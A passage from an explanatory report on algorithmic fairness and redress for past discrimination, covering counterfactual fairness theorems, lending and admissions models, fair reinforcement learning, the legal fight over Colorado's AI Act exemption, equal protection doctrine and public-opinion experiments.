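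| Principal fairness | Equal admission rates among people whose results would be the same as each other's if admitted and if rejected |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission if the applicant's race had been different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but changing only the effect of race on test scores through opportunities |

All five policies are Pareto dominated. For each one, another policy produces more graduates and admits more people from the target group. The last two do worst because they force the university to hold a lottery in which everyone has a 50 per cent chance of admission.

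The equations imply that a lottery would admit about 16,700 people from the target group and produce about 31,000 graduates. Taking the top half of each group by test score would admit just as many people from the target group and produce about 38,000 graduates, and no other policy does better on both goals. This policy uses a lower cut-off for the target group, as the bank did for group B in the savings example, so the simulation is not evidence that redress of this kind is wasteful. The loss of graduates comes from the additional requirement that each applicant's chance of admission be the same in every version of their life.

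### Why the rules almost always lose

The main theorem covers the second to fifth rules. For almost every possible population of applicants, if a policy satisfies any of these rules, there is another feasible policy that everyone concerned would prefer, whatever bonus they favour.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy must have a cut-off for each group. If the university admits someone and rejects a more promising member of the same group, it can swap them and gain graduates without losing diversity. With two groups, there are only two cut-offs to choose. Under counterfactual equalised odds, the university must fill its places and admit future graduates at the same rate in each group, and these two requirements determine both cut-offs. Suppose cut-offs of 60 and 52 fill every place and admit 70 per cent of future graduates in each group. The rule also requires equal rates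 among people who would not graduate, but these cut-offs might admit 30 per cent of them in one group and 25 per cent in the other, and the university cannot correct the difference because both cut-offs are already fixed.

The two rates could match by chance, but "almost every" means that such a match is as unlikely as a dart landing on the exact centre of a board, and that moving a few applicants across a cut-off would undo it. Mathematicians call this sense of "almost every" prevalence when the possibilities form a space of infinitely many dimensions, as they do here.

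The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be 7,000 graduates or a handful. It also concerns exact equality, so a university that tolerated a small gap between the rates might lose nothing. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can be efficient, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it is dominated in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups have distributions of a similar type.

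### How equal treatment turns into a lottery

A smaller example with only high and low test scores shows where the lottery comes from. Suppose nobody can tell exactly how an applicant would have scored in the other group, but the chances are as follows:

| Applicant | Chance of a high score in the other group | Chance of a low score in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high score | 60% | 40% |
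| Group A, low score | 10% | 90% |
| Group B, high score | 90% | 10% |
| Group B, low score | 40% | 60% |

Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of their counterparts in the other group. If the university admits everyone in group B with a high score, it must also admit all their counterparts in group A. One in ten of those counterparts has a low score, so the university must admit everyone in group A with a low score too. Some of these applicants' counterparts in group B have low scores, so the university must also admit everyone in group B with a low score. If it has places for only half the applicants, the same reasoning gives everyone a 50 per cent chance.

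Adding a characteristic that race does not influence, such as age, would not help much. The university could then treat older and younger applicants differently, but it would still have to ignore their test scores.

The result changes if each person's counterpart in the other group is certain. If everyone in group B would have scored exactly 8 points more in group A, cut-offs of 60 and 52 treat each person and their counterpart alike. Wang, Sridhar and Blei made a similar assumption when they gave every man in their simulation 2 extra points. The methods that rewrite credit records by rank also give each person a single counterpart, so a lender can use them and still prefer better applicants. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that people with the same score would have had a range of scores in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this assumption is more realistic, and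 they are probably right, but under it a university that satisfies the rule exactly has to ignore most of what it knows about applicants.

### Goals that the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the members of each group in the same order and disagrees only about how much to favour one group, but people with different goals can disagree about the order too. In the simulation, a very well prepared applicant (M = 2) has an 88 per cent chance of graduating if admitted and an 82 per cent chance if rejected, so admission adds 6 points. For an applicant with M = 0, it adds 12 points, from 38 to 50 per cent. Someone who wants the university to have many graduates will prefer the first applicant, while someone who wants more people in the country to graduate will prefer the second, even if both applicants come from the same group.

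A person who values redress may also rank the policies differently. Suppose two target-group applicants score 58 and 55, and the second would have scored 65 if the authorities had not underfunded her school. An admissions officer who cares only about how many students graduate will admit the first, while one who thinks the university owes the second a place will admit her. The second officer may prefer a policy overall even if both officers rate it poorly on the theorem's two goals.

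One can also value fairness as a limit on how an institution may pursue its goals. A ban on punishing innocent people might do badly in a comparison that counted only crime and public spending, but few people would give it up for that reason. This reply better supports a rule that compensates identifiable victims than one that leads to a lottery, since a lottery gives the woman from the underfunded school no better chance than anyone else.

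Nilforoshan and colleagues would have the university state how much it values diversity and then choose the policy with the best expected results. They don't specify the size of the bonus, but a counterfactual target could determine it. In their simulation, the groups differ only in their opportunities. If that difference is the wrong to be undone, the university should set the bonus so that it admits both groups at the same rate.

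### When a loan lowers a borrower's score

So far the applicants stay the same whatever the university decides. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, consider how a decision changes the people it concerns. In their model, a bank lends to applicants above a cut-off in each group. A borrower who repays gains points on her credit score, and one who defaults loses more. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is:

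change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

A loan therefore raises the average borrower's score only if p is above two-thirds. The bank usually needs a higher p, because it earns only interest on a good loan and can lose the whole sum on a bad one. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from repayment, it breaks even when p is 80 per cent.

In an invented group of 100 people, the bank earns $100 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses $400 on each default:

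| People | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +$50 |
| 20 | 75% | +18.75 | −$25 |
| 60 | 40% | −60 | −$200 |

Left to itself, the bank lends to the first 20 people and raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. If it lends to 40, the average rises by 14.25 points. Each loan after the 40th goes to someone who will probably default, so the gain falls back to about 10.5 points at 46 loans and to zero at 64.

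Demographic parity therefore helps this group only if the bank lends to between 20 and 46 per cent of its members. Between 46 and 64 per cent, scores still rise, but by less than if the bank had pursued only profit. Above 64 per cent, they fall. Overshooting is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then chooses a common rate that suits the larger group. Equal opportunity can also overshoot, and in groups with very unequal scores it can lead to fewer loans than profit-seeking would.

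Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from repayment, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered it. The more cautious bank lends to fewer people in both groups, so matching the rates requires fewer risky loans.

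The formula can be used to check redress loans. In the German credit data, the 22-year-old woman's predicted chance of being a good risk rose from 58 to 79 per cent when Bothmann and colleagues rewrote her record. If these were her chances of repaying, a loan would be expected to raise her score by about 28 points based on the rewritten record, but to lower it by about 20 based on her actual circumstances.

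That result depends on the assumption that a refusal does no harm. If a refusal also lowered her credit score by 20 points, for instance because she turned to a worse lender, the loan would leave her very slightly better off than the refusal. The model also measures well-being by credit scores, so it leaves out the benefits of what the loan paid for. A woman who trained as a nurse and then defaulted might still be glad to have borrowed.

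Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules help in more cases when the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, which fits the accuracy gains from correcting label bias. They also describe a more direct approach, where the bank chooses the loans that most raise the group's average score while keeping lost profit within a fixed limit. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, but no causal model of race.

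### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

A policy can change the people who apply later, so one that looks efficient today may eventually look wasteful. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a lender would end up better off by giving more weight to fairness. They use Liu and colleagues' model of changing scores, but in their version being refused a loan can lower an applicant's score.

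Suppose the bank from the previous example refuses someone with a 79 per cent chance of repaying, just below its break-even point. Lending to her would lose it $5 on average. If she repaid, her chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 85 per cent, and the bank would expect to earn $25 from it. If she defaulted, the bank could refuse her next time at no further cost. Since she has a 79 per cent chance of repaying the first loan, the prospect of a second is worth about $20 to the bank, compared with nothing if it had refused her at the start.

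Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call Rawlsian fairness, which means minimising the worse-off group's burden. Pursuing it never lowers anyone's chance of a loan. Suppose that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Then for any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy does at least as well on both profit and fairness after scores have changed, and better on one of them. For a lender that loses nothing by refusing people, the condition holds whenever repayment improves a borrower's later chance of repaying.

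If the lender instead tries to equalise the two groups' burdens, it may refuse some advantaged applicants it would otherwise have accepted. The gain from the disadvantaged group then has to outweigh the loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

The proof shows that the lender benefits from putting some extra weight on fairness, but not that it benefits from full redress. It also compares results only after scores have changed, so it leaves out the $5 the bank loses in the first round. A lender that cares about classifying people correctly can also benefit from a default that harms the borrower, because someone whose chance of repaying has fallen from 80 to 30 per cent is easier to classify. In tests on the 2003 credit scores, policies with little weight on fairness were again inferior for a lender that loses nothing by refusing people.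 The more repayment raised scores relative to the damage from defaults, the more weight on fairness was needed to beat those policies.

### Opportunity across generations

*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) extends the question to people's children. In its model, a society allocates a limited number of opportunities, such as university places, so that as many people as possible succeed at them over all generations. Equality is not a goal in itself.

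Ability, a, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both a disadvantaged and an advantaged group. The chance of success is σa for disadvantaged people and σa + τ for advantaged people. Here σ is now a fixed number that measures how much ability matters, and τ is the benefit of a better start. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged group, and so do their descendants. Successes in the next generation count for a fraction γ of those in this one.

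Suppose the last place could go to an advantaged applicant with a 52 per cent chance of success or a disadvantaged one with a 50 per cent chance. Choosing the disadvantaged applicant loses 0.02 expected successes now but has a 50 per cent chance of adding a family to the advantaged group. If such a family produces 0.01 more successes in every later generation, and γ is 0.9, those successes are worth 0.09 today. A 50 per cent chance of gaining them is worth 0.045, which is more than the 0.02 lost, so the disadvantaged applicant is the better choice.

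Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the best policy sets a lower bar for disadvantaged people whenever their share of the population is above a tipping point:

tipping point = 1 − (ασ/2τ) × [1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ))]

Here α is the number of places as a share of the population. The tipping point is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and it can never exceed 1 − α. The table applies the formula to a society with places for 20 per cent of people, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3. The middle column assumes 30 years per generation.

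| Weight on the next generation (γ) | Equivalent yearly discount | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.35% | 41% |
| 0.98 | 0.07% | 0% |

With γ at 0.9, the society favours disadvantaged applicants until disadvantaged people make up 41 per cent of the population, and then stops. At that point, the least promising advantaged person it admits has a 63 per cent chance of success, while even the ablest disadvantaged person has a 50 per cent chance. Equal standards therefore exclude every disadvantaged applicant, and the society has no further reason to help them. In this example, only a society that cares about its descendants almost as much as about itself keeps favouring disadvantaged people until no one is disadvantaged. If a better start raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points instead of 30, any concern for the future would be enough.

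This is a useful reply to people who think preferences always reduce total achievement, but it is a weak argument for redress. The society stops giving preference once doing so no longer raises total achievement, whether or not it has repaired a wrong, and it treats a family impoverished by discrimination like one that lost its money gambling. Heidari and Kleinberg say that reducing inequality also matters in its own right. Their groups are social classes, and they leave race for later work. They note evidence that well-off Black Americans are more likely than well-off White Americans to move down again, which would weaken the assumption that one success raises a family's position permanently.

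In one version of the simulation, families drift into disadvantage more easily than out of it. The society then has to favour disadvantaged applicants permanently. But if almost everyone starts out disadvantaged, the best policy gives disadvantaged applicants only a moderate preference, because a strong one would cause too large an immediate drop in successes.

### What each model assumes about success and failure

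The models reach different conclusions largely because they differ about what happens to people who fail or never get a chance.

| Model | After success | After failure | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilforoshan and colleagues | No later effects | No later effects | Lower chance of graduating |
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls, usually by more | No change |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Score rises or stays the same | Score falls or stays the same | Score falls or stays the same |
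| Heidari and Kleinberg | Family becomes advantaged | No change | No change |

Heidari and Kleinberg's society would have a reason to admit fewer disadvantaged people with low chances of success if student debt made those who dropped out poorer. If one repaid loan permanently improved the prospects of a borrower's children, Liu and colleagues' bank might do good by lending to people whose scores would probably fall. University places and consumer loans differ in how failure affects the recipient and how success affects their children, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

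### Counterfactually fair reinforcement learning

A program can learn from records how decisions change people, instead of relying on assumptions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions so as to maximise the total reward. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) extended counterfactual fairness to reinforcement learning by applying it to every decision in the series.

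*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method. Its main application is PowerED, a trial aimed at reducing misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a program chose whether each patient received a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor, based partly on patients' own reports of pain. Earlier research found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, so a program might underestimate their need for a counsellor.

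The method rewrites each patient's pain scores by rank, as Plečko and Meinshausen did with credit records, but one week at a time. From the second week, it ranks her among members of her group who had the same previous pain and the same type of call. It then gives her the score at that rank among members of the other group who had the same type of call and whose previous pain matches her rewritten score for the previous week. It rewrites the reward in the same way, then averages her actual and rewritten rewards, weighted by the size of each group. The program learns from all versions of her pain scores together, with no label showing which is real.

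The 2025 method assumed that unrecorded influences add to or subtract from a patient's score. Zhang and colleagues assume only that a single hidden factor affects each score and that the score always rises with it. They prove limits on how much unfairness remains and how much reward is lost. These limits generally tighten with more data if the estimates of the other-group scores also improve.

In simulations with up to 2,000 people, the method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and it became fairer with more data. It earned less reward than programs that used the protected attribute or merely left it out. Methods designed for single decisions were less fair because they did not account for how one week affects the next.

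The PowerED data covered 207 patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that would have been different if the patient had belonged to the other group, and the total reward in the analysis of education.

| Program | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age | Reward (education) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 45 | 46 | 66 | 35 | 57.25 |
| Leaves it out | 17 | 17 | 6 | 13 | 57.38 |
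| 2025 method | 14 | 18 | 7 | 10 | 57.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 57.27 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.04 |

The trial provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces rewards. Fairness seems not to reduce them here, but the rewards hardly differ between programs. Even random choice comes within 0.4 points of the best program, and each figure varied by about 0.5 points when the researchers repeated the analysis. The unfairness figures are also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the patients' other-group scores with their own method.

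The definition's main limitation for redress is that it changes a patient's group but keeps all earlier decisions as they were. Suppose a biased program refused a Hispanic patient a counsellor in the first week, and her pain got worse. In the second week, the method compares her with a non-Hispanic version of herself who also got no counsellor, so it leaves the effect of the first refusal in place. A clinic that wanted to make up for its own past decisions would also have to let those decisions change, as the Supreme Court did when it backdated drivers' seniority.

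## Colorado's exemption for redressing historical discrimination, in court and in public opinion

A company that favours people to make up for past discrimination may itself break anti-discrimination law. In 2024 Colorado gave companies limited protection from this risk, as part of the first broad state law on how American businesses use AI. The protection drew two constitutional challenges, and the legislature dropped it before the state had enforced any part of the law.

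### What the exemption covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which made or helped make important decisions about a person's education, job, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Companies that developed or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex or another protected attribute. Companies that used the systems also had to review them for discrimination every year.

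The definition excluded a few activities. For example, a company could test its own system for bias. It could also offer or use a system solely to widen its pool of applicants, customers or participants, to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination".

Suppose the bank in the savings example receives few applications from group B. It could use an AI system to find members of the group who have at least $40,000 and invite them to apply. This expands the pool of applicants without changing the cut-off, so the group B applicant with $30,000 is still refused. She would get a loan if the bank lowered group B's cut-off to $25,000, but the exemption would probably not have covered a system that applied the lower cut-off, because deciding on applications goes beyond expanding the pool. It would probably not have covered most methods for rewriting credit records or correcting admissions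 scores either, since they change decisions about people who have already applied.

The exemption's wording was somewhat ambiguous. A bank's customers are the people it has accepted, so a lender could have claimed that approving more members of group B expanded its "customer pool". A tool that only places advertisements, by contrast, may not have been a high-risk system, in which case it would have needed no exemption. The exemption applied most clearly to systems between these two cases, such as one that chooses which students to invite to a preparatory course.

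The exemption also required much less of a company than a counterfactual target does. The company did not have to say which wrong it was redressing, who had suffered it or how much they had lost. It did not even have to claim that there had been a wrong, because increasing diversity was enough to qualify.

### The lawsuits

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to the legal news site JD Supra, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on changes and instead postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

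On April 9, 2026, the AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the exemption as the Act's most obvious constitutional defect, because the Act prohibits differential treatment and then permits a kind that the state favors. The company argues that having to alter its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's views on racial justice would violate its freedom of speech. It also argues that the Act violates the Equal Protection Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which restricts how states may treat people differently by race, and that terms such as "historical discrimination" are too vague to obey. Each violation of the Act could have cost a company $20,000.

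The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department relies only on equal protection, and *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains its two arguments. The first is that the Act compels discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system by race until the results are equal. The second is that the Act authorises discrimination, because the exemption lets companies favour some groups on purpose.

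Colorado has not yet had to answer, because all sides agreed to pause the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket up to November 16, 2026, lists no response from the state to either complaint. Colorado does have some good replies based on the text of the Act. The definition covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful, so it arguably required companies to comply with existing law. A company can also often reduce an unequal impact without favouring anyone, for instance by dropping a test that does not predict how well people do the job.

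The exemption required no one to do anything, and it removed liability under only one state law. An employer who invited only Black engineers to apply for a job could still have faced a federal lawsuit under Title VII. Inviting more people to apply disadvantages other applicants only by adding competition.

Some precedent supports the challengers. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution that protected property owners' right to refuse buyers and tenants for any reason. The amendment didn't require anyone to discriminate, but the Court accepted that it would encourage private discrimination and involve the state in it. Whether Colorado's exemption did something similar depends largely on what "pool" meant. Their argument is weak if the exemption covered only outreach, but much stronger if it let a bank approve loans by race.

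xAI also quotes criticisms of the Act by Polis and Weiser. The passages it quotes are about the burden on industry and the confusion of having different laws in different states, not about the exemption. However, Polis's statement on signing the Act also questioned the decision to regulate results regardless of intent, which is close to the Justice Department's first argument.

### A new law without the exemption

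Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law in May 2026, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, omits both the exemption and the term "algorithmic discrimination".

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them |
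| Yearly review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Liability for discrimination | A new duty, with its own definition | Existing anti-discrimination law |
| Exemption for diversity and redress | Yes | No |

Dropping the exemption changes less than it might seem, because it was an exception to a duty that the new Act does not contain. Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws will apply to a company that uses AI for redress, and under the new Act, using an automated system is no defence. The new Act does not cover decisions about advertising and marketing, so a company can advertise to widen its pool without giving the required notices, whatever its motive. A company that favours a group when it selects people gets no protection.

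The new Act does not replace the old text until January 1, 2027, so the 2024 Act, with its exemption, seems to have been formally in force since June 30. This has had no practical effect because only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it over the summer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 Act "never implemented". Even so, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws singled it out in July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

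The lawsuit is also still open. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement under the 2024 Act or a replacement passed in the same session. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules. It may also amend its complaint, and will probably need to, because its equal protection claim is based on provisions that end on January 1.

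Weiser's department published an interim draft of those rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The Act requires him to adopt the rules by January 1. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that companies get at least another 12 months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

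It is unclear whether the bar on enforcement covers companies other than xAI. The judge's order does not limit it to xAI, but Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement behind it as covering only that company. In its letter with the draft rules, which Crenshaw quotes, the department promises to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. This suggests that Weiser expects to be able to act against at least some companies. By November 16, xAI had not requested its injunction, and no judge had ruled on whether the exemption was constitutional.

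### When a government may use race as a remedy

If a court treated the exemption as a racial classification by the state, it would apply strict scrutiny. Colorado would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the exemption and that the exemption is narrowly tailored, meaning that it does no more than that reason requires.

Remedying past discrimination is a compelling reason only in limited circumstances. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a medical school reserved places for minority applicants. The school was too new to point to discrimination of its own, and Justice Powell refused to let it rely on discrimination by society in general.

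In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a plan by Richmond, Virginia, that required the city's main building contractors to pass 30 per cent of the value of their contracts to minority-owned firms. About half the city's residents were Black, and minority-owned firms had received less than 1 per cent of its main construction contracts. But the Court held that the city should have compared the firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms, not with the city's population. The plan also covered groups such as Aleuts, an Indigenous people of Alaska, although nobody had shown that Richmond's building industry had ever discriminated against them. Later cases made clear that a government needs a "strong basis in evidence" before it adopts such a plan.

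*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023) left open the use of race to remedy past discrimination but rejected the main alternative justification, diversity. For decades, universities had been able to consider race in order to have a diverse student body. The Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because judges could not measure whether the universities had achieved their goals. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that outside university admissions, the Court's precedents recognised only two compelling reasons for a government to treat people differently by race: remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, and preventing serious and imminent danger in prisons.

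A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if it treats this as evidence of her own character or abilities. It can give her credit for the determination she showed at an underfunded school, but it cannot raise her score by the number of points that the average member of her group lost to discrimination.

Lower courts have since applied the ruling outside education. One federal programme reserves some contracts for disadvantaged small businesses, and had presumed that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. In July 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee rejected that presumption, in part because the government relied on national disparities without tying them to discrimination in the industries concerned.

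Colorado would almost certainly fail this test. As xAI points out, the 2024 Act contains no findings about past discrimination, and the exemption left companies to decide what they were redressing. The state therefore has to persuade the court that strict scrutiny does not apply, on the grounds that the Act classified nobody by race and left any such choice to private companies.

### Why contracting cases may suit algorithms better

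Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms: The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness*, argued three years before SFFA that designers of fair algorithms should look to the contracting cases rather than to university admissions. At the time, a university could consider race only as part of a flexible assessment of each person. The Supreme Court had rejected the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, but allowed its law school to consider race without assigning it a number. An algorithm cannot consider race in this way, because any weight it gives to race is a number.

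Governments that award contracts have been able to use explicit numerical preferences, if their evidence is good enough. Suppose a city treats bids from minority-owned firms as 10 per cent lower than they are. A bid of $105,000 then counts as $94,500 and beats a rival's bid of $100,000. To justify this, the city needs a study comparing the firms that are qualified with those that win contracts. If minority-owned firms make up 20 per cent of qualified firms but win 8 per cent of contracts, the gap is 12 percentage points. If differences in size and experience explain 5 of those points, the other 7 are evidence of discrimination, and the remedy should not exceed them.

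This gives designers a reason for choosing one size of correction over another, which most definitions of fairness lack. Ho and Xiang suggest that Michigan could have asked how far its own past practices had harmed minority applicants. If preferences for the children of former students had put those applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average, that figure might have supported the 20-point bonus. The result is close to a counterfactual target in which the decision-maker itself committed the wrong, as the employers did in the seniority cases.

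The same approach can also show that a group difference needs no correction, or needs correcting in the other direction. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores that treated men and women differently, because women reoffend less often. Ho and Xiang point out that part of this gap could exist because courts have convicted women less often for the same behaviour. Separate scores would then build that leniency into future decisions, while a single score might partly correct it.

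Ho and Xiang acknowledge that their approach would leave many wrongs without a remedy. An employer may know that minority students took fewer advanced computing courses because they felt unwelcome, but it could not correct for this because it did not run the courses. A new company has no history of discrimination to correct, even if it can predict that its tool will be biased. Governments have somewhat more room to act under *Croson*, because a city that spends public money in a discriminatory market may be a "passive participant" in the discrimination.

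SFFA has made the argument more important because it removed diversity as a justification, leaving remedying discrimination as the only one that could apply to most algorithms. It has also made the argument harder to use because, under Roberts's wording, the discrimination must have broken the law. Preferences for the children of former students are generally legal, so Michigan probably could not rely on them now, even if it measured their effects well. Ho and Xiang warned that the law in this area was unstable.

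### Is every use of race a preference?

Ho and Xiang assume that courts will regard most fairness methods as affirmative action, and they then look for a way to justify these methods. In "Race-Aware Algorithms" (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues instead that a court should first ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone. The company or government should have to justify that use as affirmative action, she says, only if it does discriminate.

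A model's designer can consider race in some design choices without treating any applicant differently because of race. Suppose a company finds that its interview software misunderstands Black applicants more often because few of the recordings used to train it had Black speakers. It adds more recordings of Black speakers, and the errors become rarer. The designers paid attention to race, but a white applicant has lost only an advantage that came from the software's mistakes. Kim argues more broadly that nobody is entitled to the first version of a model, and that ignoring race when designing it did not make it neutral.

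*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support for this view. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. But as Ho and Xiang note, the Court did not object to the exam's designers deliberately surveying extra minority firefighters when deciding what to test.

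Methods for redress fall on different sides of Kim's distinction. A bank that adds $15,000 to the savings of everyone in group B decides each application partly by group, so it would need a justification. Grabowicz and colleagues' method uses race in training to isolate the effect of biased clerks, then gives the same interest rate to borrowers who differ only in race. Kim's argument is a much stronger defence of that method. The argument is also easier to apply when the records are wrong than when they are accurate, since a company that corrects an error can say it is only measuring people properly.

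The dispute is over whether a designer's motive alone triggers strict scrutiny. Ho and Xiang warn that a court may treat a method as affirmative action if its purpose is to change racial outcomes, even if it avoids using race directly. SFFA concerned universities that considered the race of individual applicants, so it did not settle the question for designers who consider race only when building a model.

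### Positive action in Europe

European Union law, by contrast, allows "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. An employer does not have to prove that it caused those disadvantages. Lima and colleagues suggest that an algorithm favouring marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States but might be easier to justify in the EU.

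European law is still stricter about how mechanically an employer applies a preference than about the reason for it. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a German state to prefer equally qualified women for posts where they were underrepresented, provided the state considered each male candidate's circumstances and could make exceptions. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified woman ahead of a man. An algorithm that automatically added points for sex could fail on either ground.

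### Two experiments on public opinion

Even a legal policy may not survive if the public thinks it unfair. Marilyn Zhang would let local democracy decide whether to give Black defendants lower risk scores, and Lima and colleagues provide some evidence about how voters might react. In their two online experiments in the United States, 598 people read about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview, and 595 read about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail.

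The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend members of groups that had suffered discrimination than similar people from other groups. The discriminatory algorithm favoured historically privileged groups, and the group-blind algorithm treated similar people alike. The fourth description, a control, didn't say how the algorithm treated groups. None of the descriptions named a group or used the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

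| | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind compared with affirmative | Better on all four ratings | Better on all four ratings |
| Affirmative compared with discriminatory | Better on all four ratings | No significant difference |
| Affirmative compared with control | Less fair and less objective | Worse on all four ratings |
| What divided opinion on the affirmative algorithm | Politics | Race |

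In the hiring experiment, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals rated it about as well as the group-blind one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one. Political views made no difference to ratings of the group-blind algorithm. In the bail experiment, politics had no significant effect on opinions of the affirmative algorithm, but non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did on all four measures. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment.

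These divisions among raters were real but mattered much less than how an algorithm treated groups. They accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with roughly 14 to 24 per cent for the type of algorithm.

The affirmative algorithm did worse in bail decisions than in hiring, which is discouraging for Zhang's proposal. One might have expected less opposition in bail decisions, because releasing one defendant does not require a court to detain another, whereas inviting one applicant to an interview may deny someone else a place. Participants may have been thinking of the risk to the public, which the experiment did not measure.

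The researchers also tested whether reminding people of past injustice would change their minds. A third of the conditions included two paragraphs explaining that some groups had long suffered discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, followed by a question about how fair those decisions were. Another third included only the question, and the rest had neither. Neither the paragraphs nor the question had a significant effect on opinions of any algorithm.

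Information about injustice may still have an effect. The researchers chose samples large enough to reliably detect effects of about 4 per cent, so they could have missed one as small as the political and racial divisions. In the hiring experiment, they also recruited the people who read the two paragraphs a week later than the others, so that comparison was not fully random.

Lima and colleagues think people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who has been wronged. When asked which groups were historically marginalised, 82 per cent of participants mentioned racial minorities, 23 per cent women or men, 16 per cent people on low incomes and 13 per cent LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. These differences fit the explanation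 but do not establish it, since people's politics could shape both which groups they name and what they think of the algorithms.

The researchers suggest that personal accounts of discrimination might persuade people where general statements did not. People might also react differently to a more specific remedy, such as the kidney policy, which gives particular patients back the waiting time they lost because of a formula. Participants judged only a system that favoured unnamed groups by an unstated amount, for wrongs described in general terms or not at all.
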